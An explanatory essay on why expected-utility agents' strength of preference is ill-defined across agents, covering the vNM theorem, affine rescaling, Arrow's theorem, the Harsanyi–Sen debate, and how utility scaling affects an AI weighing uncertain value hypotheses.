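# Why strength of preference is ill-defined for expected-utility agents

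## What an agent's preferences fix about its utility function

Expected utility theory, decision theory's standard account of choice under risk, assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. It ranks risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, derived these numbers from the agent's preferences. Preferences do not determine where zero lies on the utility scale or how large a unit is. Because they leave the size of the unit open, two agents' preferences do not settle which of them wants something more, so an agent with utility 1,000 for an outcome does not necessarily want it more than an agent with utility 3 for it.

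### Outcomes and lotteries

An outcome describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 40% chance of one and a 60% chance of another. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize, and a prize may itself be a lottery.

The theory uses lotteries because choices between sure outcomes reveal only the order of an agent's preferences. Economists of the early twentieth century such as Vilfredo Pareto thought that an order was all anyone could have. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, then, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts their case, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit the choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Because the numbers are arbitrary apart from their order, comparing their averages is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*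 (2015) gives an example. A gamble with an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while one with an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first ranks higher. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now ranks higher.

Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that an agent's choices among gambles carry more information than its choices among certain outcomes. Von Neumann later found a simpler version of this idea, and he and Morgenstern worked out which preferences it applies to.

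### The four axioms and the theorem

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But someone might reasonably have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Many decision theorists therefore require only that it be possible to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences without breaking any other rule.

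Transitivity means that an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. The usual defence of this condition is that violating it costs money. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A, so it ends up with A again and less money.

Continuity requires that if the agent prefers C to B and B to A, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is then so terrible that the agent refuses every chance of it, however small. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that these people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

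Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. It requires that if an agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third option. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the 1950s that tests this. In one version, the agent first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain sum. Many of them then prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced on both sides by a 66% chance of nothing, so independence requires the same preference in both.

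The agent must also be indifferent between a lottery over lotteries and the simple lottery with the same overall chances, a bookkeeping condition that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as a fifth axiom.

One can doubt whether rationality requires any given one of these axioms, but this makes little difference here, because strength of preference is ill-defined even for an agent that obeys them all.

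The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. Such a function is called a vNM utility function. The theorem also shows that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that v is a vNM utility function for the same preferences exactly when v = αu + β for some constants α > 0 and β.

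The idea behind the first part is simple when there are finitely many outcomes, since the agent then has a best and a worst outcome. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each other outcome and some lottery between the best and the worst. The chance of the best in that lottery can serve as the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace each prize in any lottery with its matching lottery between best and worst, and the bookkeeping condition lets us reduce the result to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the original lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one.

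### Reading utilities off indifference

The same idea gives a way to measure utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign utility 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then vary the chances in a lottery between those two until you are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If you are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

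The two reference outcomes need not be the best and the worst. Suppose a has utility 0, b has utility 1, and the agent prefers c to both. To find c's utility, we find the lottery between a and c that the agent considers exactly as good as b. If that lottery gives c with probability x, then 1 = x·u(c), so c has utility 1/x, which is 2 when the chance is even. For an outcome d that is worse than a, we find the lottery between b and d that the agent considers exactly as good as a. If the chance in that lottery is even, d has utility −1.

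The method finds an agent's utilities by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility, which looks circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that the method uses this principle to infer desires from choices, and that the method can fail. For example, an agent might rank c between a and b but not be indifferent between c and any lottery over a and b. The axioms rule out such failures.

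Two agents, Ana and Ben, each have four options, P, Q, R and S. For simplicity, each option leads to one outcome for certain.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Ana likes P and R equally, likes Q and S equally, and prefers either of P and R to either of Q and S. Between two lotteries, she prefers the one with the greater total chance of P or R, and this rule fully describes her preferences over these options.

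Ben likes Q best, then S, then P, then R. His utility for S is 2 because he is indifferent between S and a 40% chance of Q with a 60% chance of R, and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2. His utility for P is 1 because he is indifferent between P and a 20% chance of Q with an 80% chance of R. Ben's preferences don't determine the 5 for Q or the 0 for R. Whoever wrote the table chose those two numbers, and could have chosen any others with Q's above R's.

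### Why two reference values settle the rest

Suppose that u and v are both vNM utility functions for one agent, and that the agent prefers x to y. Take any outcome z that ranks between them. Then u(z) lies between u(y) and u(x), so there is a probability λ with

u(z) = λu(x) + (1 − λ)u(y), that is, λ = [u(z) − u(y)] / [u(x) − u(y)].

The agent is therefore indifferent between z and a lottery with chance λ of x and chance 1 − λ of y. Since v represents the same preferences, it too must give z and that lottery equal values:

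v(z) = λv(x) + (1 − λ)v(y).

Substituting for λ gives v(z) = αu(z) + β, where

α = [v(x) − v(y)] / [u(x) − u(y)] and β = [u(x)v(y) − u(y)v(x)] / [u(x) − u(y)].

Both functions rank x above y, so α is positive. Neither α nor β depends on z, so the same constants work for every outcome ranked between x and y. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) proves the result this way, and the remaining cases need only a different lottery. If z ranks above x, the agent is indifferent between x and some lottery over z and y. If z ranks below y, the agent is indifferent between y and some lottery over x and z. In both cases, solving for v(z) gives the same α and β.

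Conversely, any positive affine transformation αu + β represents the same preferences as u. Its expected value is α times the expected value of u, plus β, so the ranking of lotteries doesn't change, since α is positive. For an agent that is indifferent between everything, there are no x and y to start from, but this case is trivial because every constant function represents its preferences.

If we rescale Ben's utility function so that R is 3 and Q is 53, then α = (53 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 10 and β = (5 × 3 − 0 × 53)/5 = 3. P must then be 13 and S must be 23. Any other number for S would imply the wrong odds for the lottery between Q and R that he finds exactly as good as S.

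### What survives a change of scale

The numbers in the two versions of Ben's utility function differ everywhere, although Ben is the same in both.

| | Ben as first written | Ben times 10, plus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of S | 2 | 23 |
| Utility of Q divided by utility of S | 2.5 | about 2.3 |
| Difference between Q and S | 3 | 30 |
| Difference between S and R | 2 | 20 |
| First difference divided by second | 1.5 | 1.5 |

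The level of S changes, and so does the ratio of two levels, so it means nothing to call Q two and a half times as good for Ben as S. A single difference changes too, apart from its sign, which records only which of the two options he prefers. The ratio of one difference to another is the same in both columns, and the algebra shows why this holds for every positive affine transformation:

[v(a) − v(b)] / [v(c) − v(d)] = α[u(a) − u(b)] / α[u(c) − u(d)] = [u(a) − u(b)] / [u(c) − u(d)].

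Subtracting one utility from another removes the constant β, and dividing one difference by another removes α. Our measurements were ratios of this kind too. Ben's 40% is the difference in utility between S and R divided by the difference in utility between Q and R.

Temperature behaves in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 degrees Celsius is 68. The number doubles only in Celsius, so the doubling doesn't mean that the warmer day is twice as warm. A rise of 10 degrees Celsius is a rise of 18 degrees Fahrenheit, but two rises that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit. Scales like these, whose zero and unit are conventional, are called interval scales. A vNM utility function is also an interval scale.

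The comparison holds between the possible scales of one agent, but not between the scales of two agents. We can convert an old thermometer's unfamiliar markings to Celsius by reading it beside a Celsius thermometer, first in melting ice and then in boiling water, because both instruments measure the same temperature. Ana and Ben share no such fixed point. We can give both of them Q, but Q is the worst that Ana can get from the table and the best that Ben can get, and neither one's preferences include anything about how the other's 0 or 5 compares with their own. The uniqueness theorem doesn't provide a conversion either, because it relates two functions that represent the same preferences, and Ana and Ben have different preferences.

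*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* makes the stronger claim that if maximizing utility were relevantly like running a fever, the problem of comparing persons would never have arisen, and that a device for reading people's utilities would not remove it. On that view, the problem arises because there are different subjects, rather than because anyone's mind is hidden. That claim is debatable, but the narrower one, that preferences over lotteries don't put different people's utilities on a common scale, follows from the mathematics alone.

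### Two senses of strength

"How strongly does Ben prefer Q to S?" can therefore mean two things. The first is how that preference compares with another of Ben's own, such as his preference for S over R. This is intensity within an agent, and Ben's utility function determines it as a ratio of 1.5 to 1, whatever the scale. Philosophers dispute whether such ratios should be called intensities, and Greaves discusses a similar dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The second is how Ben's preference compares with one of Ana's. This is strength between agents, and their preferences do not determine it. In the table, Ben's preference for Q over P spans 4 units and Ana's preference for P over Q spans 1. If we divide all of Ben's numbers by 40, his preference spans only a tenth of a unit, but he still makes all the same choices.

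People often compare how strongly different agents prefer things. *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) opens with two children and a choice of soup for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and has no strong feelings about clam chowder. Both children accept this description, which seems to imply that Adam cares more about which soup they have. But their preferences between the two soups, taken alone, show only that Adam prefers chowder and Eve prefers tomato.

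We can't tell from two agents' rankings whose preferences are stronger, even if they rank everything alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the holiday example. Suppose you and I both rank Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and both find Bangkok as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. For me, Amsterdam might be a living hell and Cardiff a dream come true, while for you Amsterdam is quite bad and Cardiff is bad. We could differ in this way even if we agreed about every lottery.

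We also can't identify an agent with weaker preferences by finding that it is indifferent in a few places where another agent has a preference. Denti proves that if one agent ranks x at least as high as y whenever another agent does, and both obey the axioms, then either the two have identical preferences or the first is indifferent between everything. Suppose a milder Ben is indifferent between P and R but otherwise shares Ben's order over the four options. The original Ben prefers P, which is worth 1 to him, to a lottery with a 10% chance of Q and a 90% chance of R, which is worth 0.5. The milder Ben finds P no better than R and likes Q more than R, so he must prefer the lottery to P. Because this reverses one of Ben's preferences, the milder Ben does not simply hold Ben's preferences more weakly.

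The same is true of one agent whose goals change. Suppose Ben preferred Q to P yesterday, but wakes up today with Ana's preferences and so prefers P to Q. He may wonder whether he cares about the matter more than he used to. His old preferences determine one family of utility functions and his new preferences determine another. Each family has its own free scale, and the two scales aren't connected just because both families belong to Ben.

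## When the free scale changes a decision

Ben's two unconnected scales don't affect his decisions as long as he only has to act on the preferences he has today. But when someone adds one agent's utilities to another's, the choice of scale for each agent can change which option has the highest total.

### One agent choosing for itself

Rescaling an agent's utility function doesn't affect its choices if we rescale every outcome in the same way. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* (Liron, 2016) describes someone with utility 3 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate, who prefers an even chance of chocolate (expected utility 4) to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both utilities gives 7 and 12. Half of 12 is 6, which is less than 7, so the same person now seems to prefer vanilla. Readers of the post pointed out that this calculation overlooks a third outcome, getting neither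 flavour, which implicitly had utility 0. If we add 4 to that as well, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, and it beats vanilla by 1, as before.

If we rescale the utilities of only some of an agent's outcomes, we describe an agent with different preferences. But we can rescale all of one agent's utilities and leave another agent's alone without changing either agent's preferences.

### Adding two agents' utilities

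Suppose that Ana and Ben have to share a single option, and a friend chooses it by adding up their utilities.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana plus Ben, as first written | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana times 10, plus Ben | 11 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

With the original numbers, Q wins 5 to 2. If we multiply Ana's utility function by 10, P wins 11 to 5. Ana and Ben each still rank all lotteries as they did before.

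If we multiply Ana's function by k, P totals k + 1 and Q totals 5, so P wins whenever k is greater than 4. The friend can rule out R and S without knowing k. Ana is indifferent between P and R and between Q and S, but Ben prefers P to R and Q to S, so R totals 1 less than P and S totals 3 less than Q. But Ana prefers P to Q and Ben prefers Q to P, so the choice between those two depends on the scale.

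The choice of zero points doesn't change which option has the highest total, since adding 100 to Ben's function adds 100 to every total. But it does matter under some other rules. Suppose the friend picks the option whose lower utility is highest. With the original numbers P wins, because it gives both people 1 and every other option gives one of them 0. If we add 3 to all of Ana's numbers, the lower utility is 1 under P and 3 under Q, so Q wins. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) classifies comparisons between people along these lines. Comparing their gains and losses requires a common unit, and comparing how well off they are also requires a common zero, but preferences over lotteries provide neither.

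The friend could use a rule that gives the same answer whatever the scales, but Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that all such rules have serious drawbacks. The theorem sets four conditions on rules that turn people's utility functions into a single consistent ranking. The rule must work for any utility functions, must rank x above y if everyone does, must rank any two options using only people's utilities for those two, and must not simply follow one person's preferences. If there are at least three options and utilities aren't comparable between people, no rule satisfies all four. List notes that this remains true when we know everyone's preferences over lotteries.

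The lotteries don't help. If the friend looks only at P and Q, we can rewrite Ana's function so that P is 1 and Q is 0, and Ben's so that P is 0 and Q is 1. A rule that doesn't depend on scale must give the same result for these numbers as for the original ones, so its result can depend only on who prefers which option. Adding utilities satisfies all four conditions once there is a common unit. Setting every agent's range to one supplies a unit, but it breaks the third condition because the comparison between P and Q then depends partly on the other options.

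### Risk, effort and price

To choose between P and Q, the friend needs to know whether the difference between them is larger for Ana or for Ben, but can't learn this from their utility functions. Ben's willingness to gamble for Q doesn't settle the question either. If he had P for certain, he would swap it for a 25% chance of Q and a 75% chance of R, his worst option. We often judge how much people want something by what they will risk, do or pay to get it, but people take such risks either because they want the prize badly or because they have little to lose. Ben's choice shows only how the two compare. For him, the difference between Q and R is more than four times the difference between P and R, which would still be true if both differences were a thousandth of the size.

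We can't even test Ana this way with the four options. They have only two levels of utility for her, so she never has to risk a middling option for a better one. We could add an option that she ranks between Q and P, and find out how much risk she would take to get P instead. But that would again compare one of her utility differences with another.

We can measure everyone's work in hours, but that isn't enough to compare how much people care. Suppose Ben would work up to 6 hours to get Q rather than P, and Ana would work up to 3 hours to get P rather than Q. Assume for simplicity that each hour an agent works is as unpleasant for that agent as the last. Ben cares twice as much as Ana only if an hour of work is as bad for her as it is for him. If it is three times as bad for her, she cares one and a half times as much as he does. Their choices are the same either way. The 4 units between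 Q and P in Ben's function are worth 6 hours of his work, so each hour lowers his utility by 2/3 of a unit. Ana's 1 unit is worth 3 hours of her work, so each hour lowers her utility by 1/3 of a unit. When we multiply Ana's function by 10, the difference between P and Q becomes 10 and each hour lowers her utility by 10/3, so she still stops at 3 hours.

Comparing what people would pay has the same problem. Ben might pay £40 to get his way and Ana only £10, but a pound may matter more to Ana, so treating money as a common unit assumes what we wanted to find out. The economist Robbins (1932) made a related point against a popular argument for redistribution. Its premise is that each person values extra income less the more they have. It concludes that a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does, so moving money from the rich man to the poor man raises total utility, provided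 that it doesn't much affect production. Robbins objected that the premise is only about different amounts of income for one person, so it doesn't support a comparison between two people. When I buy bread at sixpence a loaf, I compare the bread with whatever else sixpence would buy me. Economists can explain the sale without comparing my satisfaction with the baker's.

Robbins also argued that if we disagree about whether someone prefers n to m at certain prices, we can ask him or watch what he does, but neither test would settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than someone else gets from £2,000. His objection applies both to assuming that the higher bidder wants the thing more and to assuming that a pound matters more to the poorer bidder. Robbins thought that no evidence of any kind could settle such questions, but we need only the weaker and less controversial claim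 that choices can't settle them.

Risk, effort and price all fail for the same reason. Each test looks for a point at which the agent is indifferent, and so produces an equation of the form

u(a) − u(b) = k[u(c) − u(d)].

The test measures k, which is a ratio of two differences and so can't determine the scale. To compare Ana with Ben, we would need an equation with her function on one side and his on the other, but each person's choices depend only on their own function. Even if Ana gave something up so that Ben could have Q, this would show how much his having Q matters to her, not how much it matters to him.

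List considers a case in which two people behave identically but one is a thousand times more susceptible to pleasure and pain. The hypothesis that they are equally susceptible is simpler, but both hypotheses fit all their choices.

### Probability multiplied by scale

The free scale also matters when only one set of preferences counts but we don't know which. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) describes a version of this problem from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a very capable AI tries to do what humanity would want if it were smarter and had thought for longer. The AI is uncertain what that is, but each hypothesis describes preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The AI's choice can depend on how the utility functions are scaled if it does what seems right, which is to weight each hypothesis's utility function by its probability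 and maximize the expected total. For example, suppose it is unsure whether to maximize the number of paperclips or staples. If we double the utility function for staples, the AI will give staples more weight, although the doubled function represents the same preferences.

Philosophers face this problem when they ask how someone unsure which moral theory is right should act. Some propose maximizing expected choice-worthiness, which is the average of how good an option is under each theory, weighted by the probability of that theory. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* applies this only where we can make quantitative comparisons across theories, since the expectation would otherwise be undefined.

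Fallenstein and Stiennon show exactly how the scale enters the AI's decision. Let pᵢ be the probability of hypothesis i, and let uᵢ be a utility function that represents its preferences. Let mᵢ be the lowest value of uᵢ, and sᵢ the difference between its highest and lowest values. Then

uᵢ(x) = sᵢnᵢ(x) + mᵢ,

where nᵢ represents the same preferences but runs from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an option x is

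Σ pᵢuᵢ(x) = Σ pᵢsᵢnᵢ(x) + Σ pᵢmᵢ.

The last sum is the same for every option, so we can drop it without changing the ranking. We can also divide what is left by the positive number Σ pⱼsⱼ. The AI therefore ranks options by

Σ Lᵢnᵢ(x), where Lᵢ = pᵢsᵢ / Σ pⱼsⱼ.

Fallenstein and Stiennon call Lᵢ the "loudness" of hypothesis i. Loudnesses add up to 1, and the AI acts as if they were its probabilities and every utility function ran from 0 to 1. Since the decision depends on pᵢ and sᵢ only through their product, doubling the scale of one hypothesis has the same effect as doubling its odds against each of the others.

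Suppose the AI is 90% confident that it serves Ana and 10% confident that it serves Ben. Ana's utility function has a range of 1 and Ben's has a range of 5. Multiplying each probability by the matching range gives 0.9 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, and dividing each product by their sum, 1.4, gives loudnesses of about 0.64 and 0.36. If we multiply Ben's function by 10, the products become 0.9 and 5, and the loudnesses become about 0.15 and 0.85.

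| | Ben as first written | Ben times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness of Ana's preferences | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Loudness of Ben's preferences | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Expected utility of P | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Expected utility of Q | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Expected utility of R | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of S | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The AI chooses P in the first column and Q in the second. It switches to Q once we multiply Ben's function by more than 2.25, which raises the magnitude of his preferences above 5/9.

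In the second column, the AI still thinks there is only a 10% chance that it serves Ben, so his loudness of 0.85 is not a degree of confidence. But we couldn't infer that 10% from the AI's choices. Another AI might keep Ben's function as first written and think there is a 10/19 chance (about 53%) that it serves him. The two AIs would have the same loudnesses, so they would rank all lotteries over the four options the same way. Loudness also depends on how we normalize the functions. If we measured each function by the difference between P and Q, instead of between its best and worst options, the loudnesses in the first column would be 0.69 and 0.31, but the AI would make the same decisions.

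The AI might be able to find out whose preferences count, unlike the friend who chooses for both Ana and Ben. As Fallenstein and Stiennon point out, there is no information to gather about who is right when members of a society have conflicting interests. How much the AI should risk to find out also depends on the scale. Suppose it can ask and get a reliable answer, but if the attempt fails, it is left with R. If the attempt succeeds, the AI will choose P for Ana or Q for Ben, which has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. P without asking is worth 1 and R is worth 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 80%. If we multiply Ben's function by 10, a successful attempt is worth 5.9 and Q without asking is worth 5, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 18%.

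The AI could avoid the problem by acting only on the most likely hypothesis. It would then be indifferent between P and R, because Ana is, even though P is better if the AI serves Ben and just as good if it serves Ana. It would also ignore a hypothesis that was 49% likely.

### Learning another agent's preferences

One might object that probabilities mean something on their own, and that merging them with scales loses this meaning. If we had intuitions about both, we could estimate each separately and multiply them. Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that we have intuitions about probabilities, but doubt that we have them about scales. They cite MacAskill's thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), which argues that our intuitions often support comparisons between moral theories, and reply that it is far from clear that they always do.

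They think the difficulty is greater when an AI is trying to learn another agent's preferences. The AI then uses utility functions only to describe the other agent's behaviour, and many functions describe the same behaviour. Suppose the AI watches someone who has either Ana's or Ben's preferences, and it starts out 90% confident that they are Ana's. If the person chooses P over R, this is some evidence for Ben's preferences, because Ben would always choose P over R, while Ana is indifferent and might choose either. If Ana would choose P half the time, the probability of Ben's preferences rises from 10% to about 18%. If the person chooses Q over P, the AI can rule out Ana's preferences.

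None of this helps the AI choose between a function for Ben that runs from 0 to 5 and one that runs from 0 to 50, because both predict the same choices. Observations can therefore change pᵢ but not sᵢ. If the AI becomes certain whose preferences the person has, only one function is left and it no longer needs to compare scales. Until then, its decision can depend on how the scales compare, even though the person's choices provide no evidence about that.

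An observer can't infer from choices that both functions have the same range, any more than Ben could when he woke up with Ana's preferences. Both hypotheses are about the same person, so the ranges would match if each person had a single capacity for caring about things, but that is an extra assumption.

Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest that we might as well choose the loudnesses directly. Given the probabilities, every choice of loudnesses corresponds to a choice of relative scales. If the AI is 90% confident in Ana's preferences and we make the two loudnesses equal, we in effect give Ben's function nine times the range of Ana's. If we set the loudnesses to 0.9 and 0.1, we give both functions the same range. No amount of watching the person would give the AI a reason to prefer one of these choices to the other.

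## Utility differences as a measure of intensity within one agent

The free choice of scale does not affect comparisons between two preferences of the same agent. In any unit, Ben's utility difference between Q and S is one and a half times his difference between S and R. This ratio comes entirely from the chances that make a lottery between Q and R as good to him as S. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether such chances measure the intensity of preferences, and so whether Ben prefers Q to S one and a half times as strongly as he prefers S to R.

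### Asking about intensity without lotteries

We could try asking Ben about intensity directly. Suppose we name three sums of money, £0, £25 and £100, and he judges that going from nothing to £25 would be exactly as big an improvement for him as going from £25 to £100. We can record this by giving the three sums values of 0, 5 and 10. A function v that records such judgements is called a measurable value function. It represents a ranking of differences, so that

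the step from y up to x is at least as big as the step from w up to z exactly when v(x) − v(y) ≥ v(z) − v(w).

If there are enough outcomes to compare, v is unique up to a positive affine transformation, just as vNM utility is. With only a few outcomes, it may be less tightly determined. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give an example with three outcomes, where values of 0, 1 and 3 rank all the differences in the same order as values of 0, 1 and 4. Some people may be able to rank differences but not say anything more exact. Gerasimou models people who can say that they prefer school A to school B more than they prefer school C to school D, without assuming that the comparison is based on numerical values. Ben's judgement is more informative because he says that two steps are equal, which puts the value of £25 exactly halfway between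 the values of the other two sums.

Ben is indifferent between £25 for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of £100 and a 30% chance of nothing. If we set his vNM utility u at 0 for nothing and 1 for £100, then £25 has utility 0.7.

| | £0 | £25 | £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| v, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

On v the two steps are equal, but on u the lower step is 7/3 times the upper one. Rescaling can't remove this disagreement because it doesn't change ratios of differences. Ben still satisfies the axioms, since he maximizes the expected value of u, and the axioms don't involve v.

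If Ben cared only about the average amount of money, he would accept a 25% chance of £100 in place of £25. He wants a higher chance because £25 is already halfway to £100 on his v. If he maximized the expected value of v, a 50% chance would be enough. He requires 70%, and the dispute is about the remaining 20 percentage points.

### Why a utility difference might not measure intensity

Daniel Ellsberg's *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) separated the older notion of measurable utility from the new one. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) lists as a fallacy the inference that a bigger utility difference means a stronger preference for the change. As Bouyssou and Vansnick explain this position, one function, u, represents preferences between lotteries, and another, v, represents comparisons between differences. A function that represents one of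 these relations needn't represent the other.

It was easy to confuse u with v. Economists had long used something like v under the name "cardinal utility", but gradually gave it up because they could derive most of their results from rankings alone and had trouble saying how to observe a difference in preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then seemed to have found a way to measure cardinal utility. Economists also generally assumed that an extra pound adds less to v the more money one has, and that people dislike risk. These assumptions make v and u curve the same way, which may have added to the confusion.

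At a 1952 conference in Paris, Maurice Allais argued that equating u with v gives a very restrictive theory, one that takes account of a gamble's average v but ignores how widely the possible values are spread around that average. Some defenders of expected utility, including Leonard Savage, replied that v doesn't exist or that nobody can measure it. Others, including Luce and Raiffa, replied that u and v are different functions and that u already allows for the spread. Ben's case fits Luce and Raiffa's reply. A 70% chance of £100 has an average v of 7, compared with 5 for the certain £25, and he demands those 2 extra units before he will take the risk.

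The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a more basic objection. Even when we look only at lotteries, they argued, we don't have to use vNM utilities. Take Ben's utilities for R, P, S and Q, which are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and square them to get 0, 1, 4 and 25. If we averaged the new numbers, we would get the wrong ranking. A 40% chance of Q with a 60% chance of R would come to 10, although Ben finds it exactly as good as S, which now has 4. But we can change the rule to match. We take the square root of each number, average the roots, and square the result. The lottery then comes to (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0)² = 4, as it should. In general, if w = f(u) for some increasing function f, then

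W = f(Σ pᵢ f⁻¹(wᵢ))

ranks all lotteries exactly as expected utility does. With the squared numbers, the difference between Q and S is 21 and the difference between S and R is 4, so the ratio is 5.25 instead of 1.5. Both versions fit every choice that Ben would make.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Sen's objection

Sen and Weymark criticized John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem (1955) starts with a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person and another by how good they are overall. It assumes that all these rankings obey the vNM axioms and together satisfy the Pareto principle, under which a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. The theorem shows that we can choose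 a vNM utility function for each person so that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected sum of these functions.

Sen objected that a sum of vNM utilities might not be a sum of well-being. We can imagine two people who both have Ben's u and v, and stipulate that their scales match. One policy gives them £25 each, and a second gives one of them £100 and the other nothing. Both policies total 10 on v, but on u the equal policy totals 1.4 and the unequal one totals 1. Ranking the policies by total u is utilitarian if u measures well-being. If v measures well-being, the same ranking is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with either description.

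Sen wrote in 1976 that his own numbers for welfare reflected introspection, and that nobody should expect to infer them from his behaviour. Harsanyi replied in 1977 that if Sen agreed that we should choose policies by adding up vNM utilities, then refusing to call them measures of welfare was only an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Their dispute was about well-being, but it applies to intensity of preference too. Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of preferences. If a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer, asking how much better one outcome is for them amounts to asking how much more they prefer it.

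John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi by appealing to the theory of measurement. Measurements of length, for example, reflect more than which rod is longer, because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths. Expected utility theory also has an operation as well as a ranking, which is mixing two lotteries with given chances. The vNM utility of a mixture is the average of the two lotteries' utilities, weighted by those chances, but Ben's squared numbers don't average in this way.

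In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agrees that he and Sen had ignored this feature of the theory. But he denies that it gives a compelling normative reason to treat utility as cardinal, that is, to attach meaning to ratios of differences. The squared numbers also respect mixing if we combine them by the matching rule. Similarly, we could give a rod of n inches the number 2ⁿ and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end, and we would still describe every rod correctly. Weymark also shows that a different proposal by Broome adds a relation of strength of preference to the axioms, so it needs the kind of judgement that v records.

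Weymark's reply shows that the numbers are partly conventional, but the ratio of 1.5 is a real fact about Ben's preferences between lotteries, whichever numbers we use to express it. A 4-inch rod is still as long as two 2-inch rods end to end if we label the rods 16 and 4. Similarly, Ben is still indifferent between S and a 40% chance of Q if we square his utilities. The disagreement is about whether the ratio is also a fact about intensity.

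### What else intensity could be

Defining utility as strength of preference doesn't show that the function we get from preferences between lotteries measures that strength. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood defines an agent's utility function as a measure of how strongly the agent prefers some prospects to others, so that a greater difference in utility means a stronger preference. He treats it as a further claim that a rational agent's utility for a prospect equals its expected utility, and he argues against the version of decision theory that makes this claim.

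He distinguishes two ways of understanding utility. For a formalist, the agent's ranking of prospects is the only psychological fact, and a utility function redescribes it. For a realist, the strength of a preference is a fact about the agent's mind separate from the ranking, though the ranking may reveal it. Ben's two functions are a problem only for the realist. A formalist can say that "the lower step is 7/3 times the upper one" is shorthand for Ben's preferences between lotteries, and that his remark about equal improvements concerns something else.

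Broome is more doubtful that we have any prior notion for vNM utility to capture. He thinks we know what it means for one thing to be better than another, but doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better it is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made a similar suggestion by comparing utility with temperature. People could once only say which of two things was hotter, until thermometry gave meaning to comparisons between differences in temperature. Choices between lotteries might do the same for differences in goodness.

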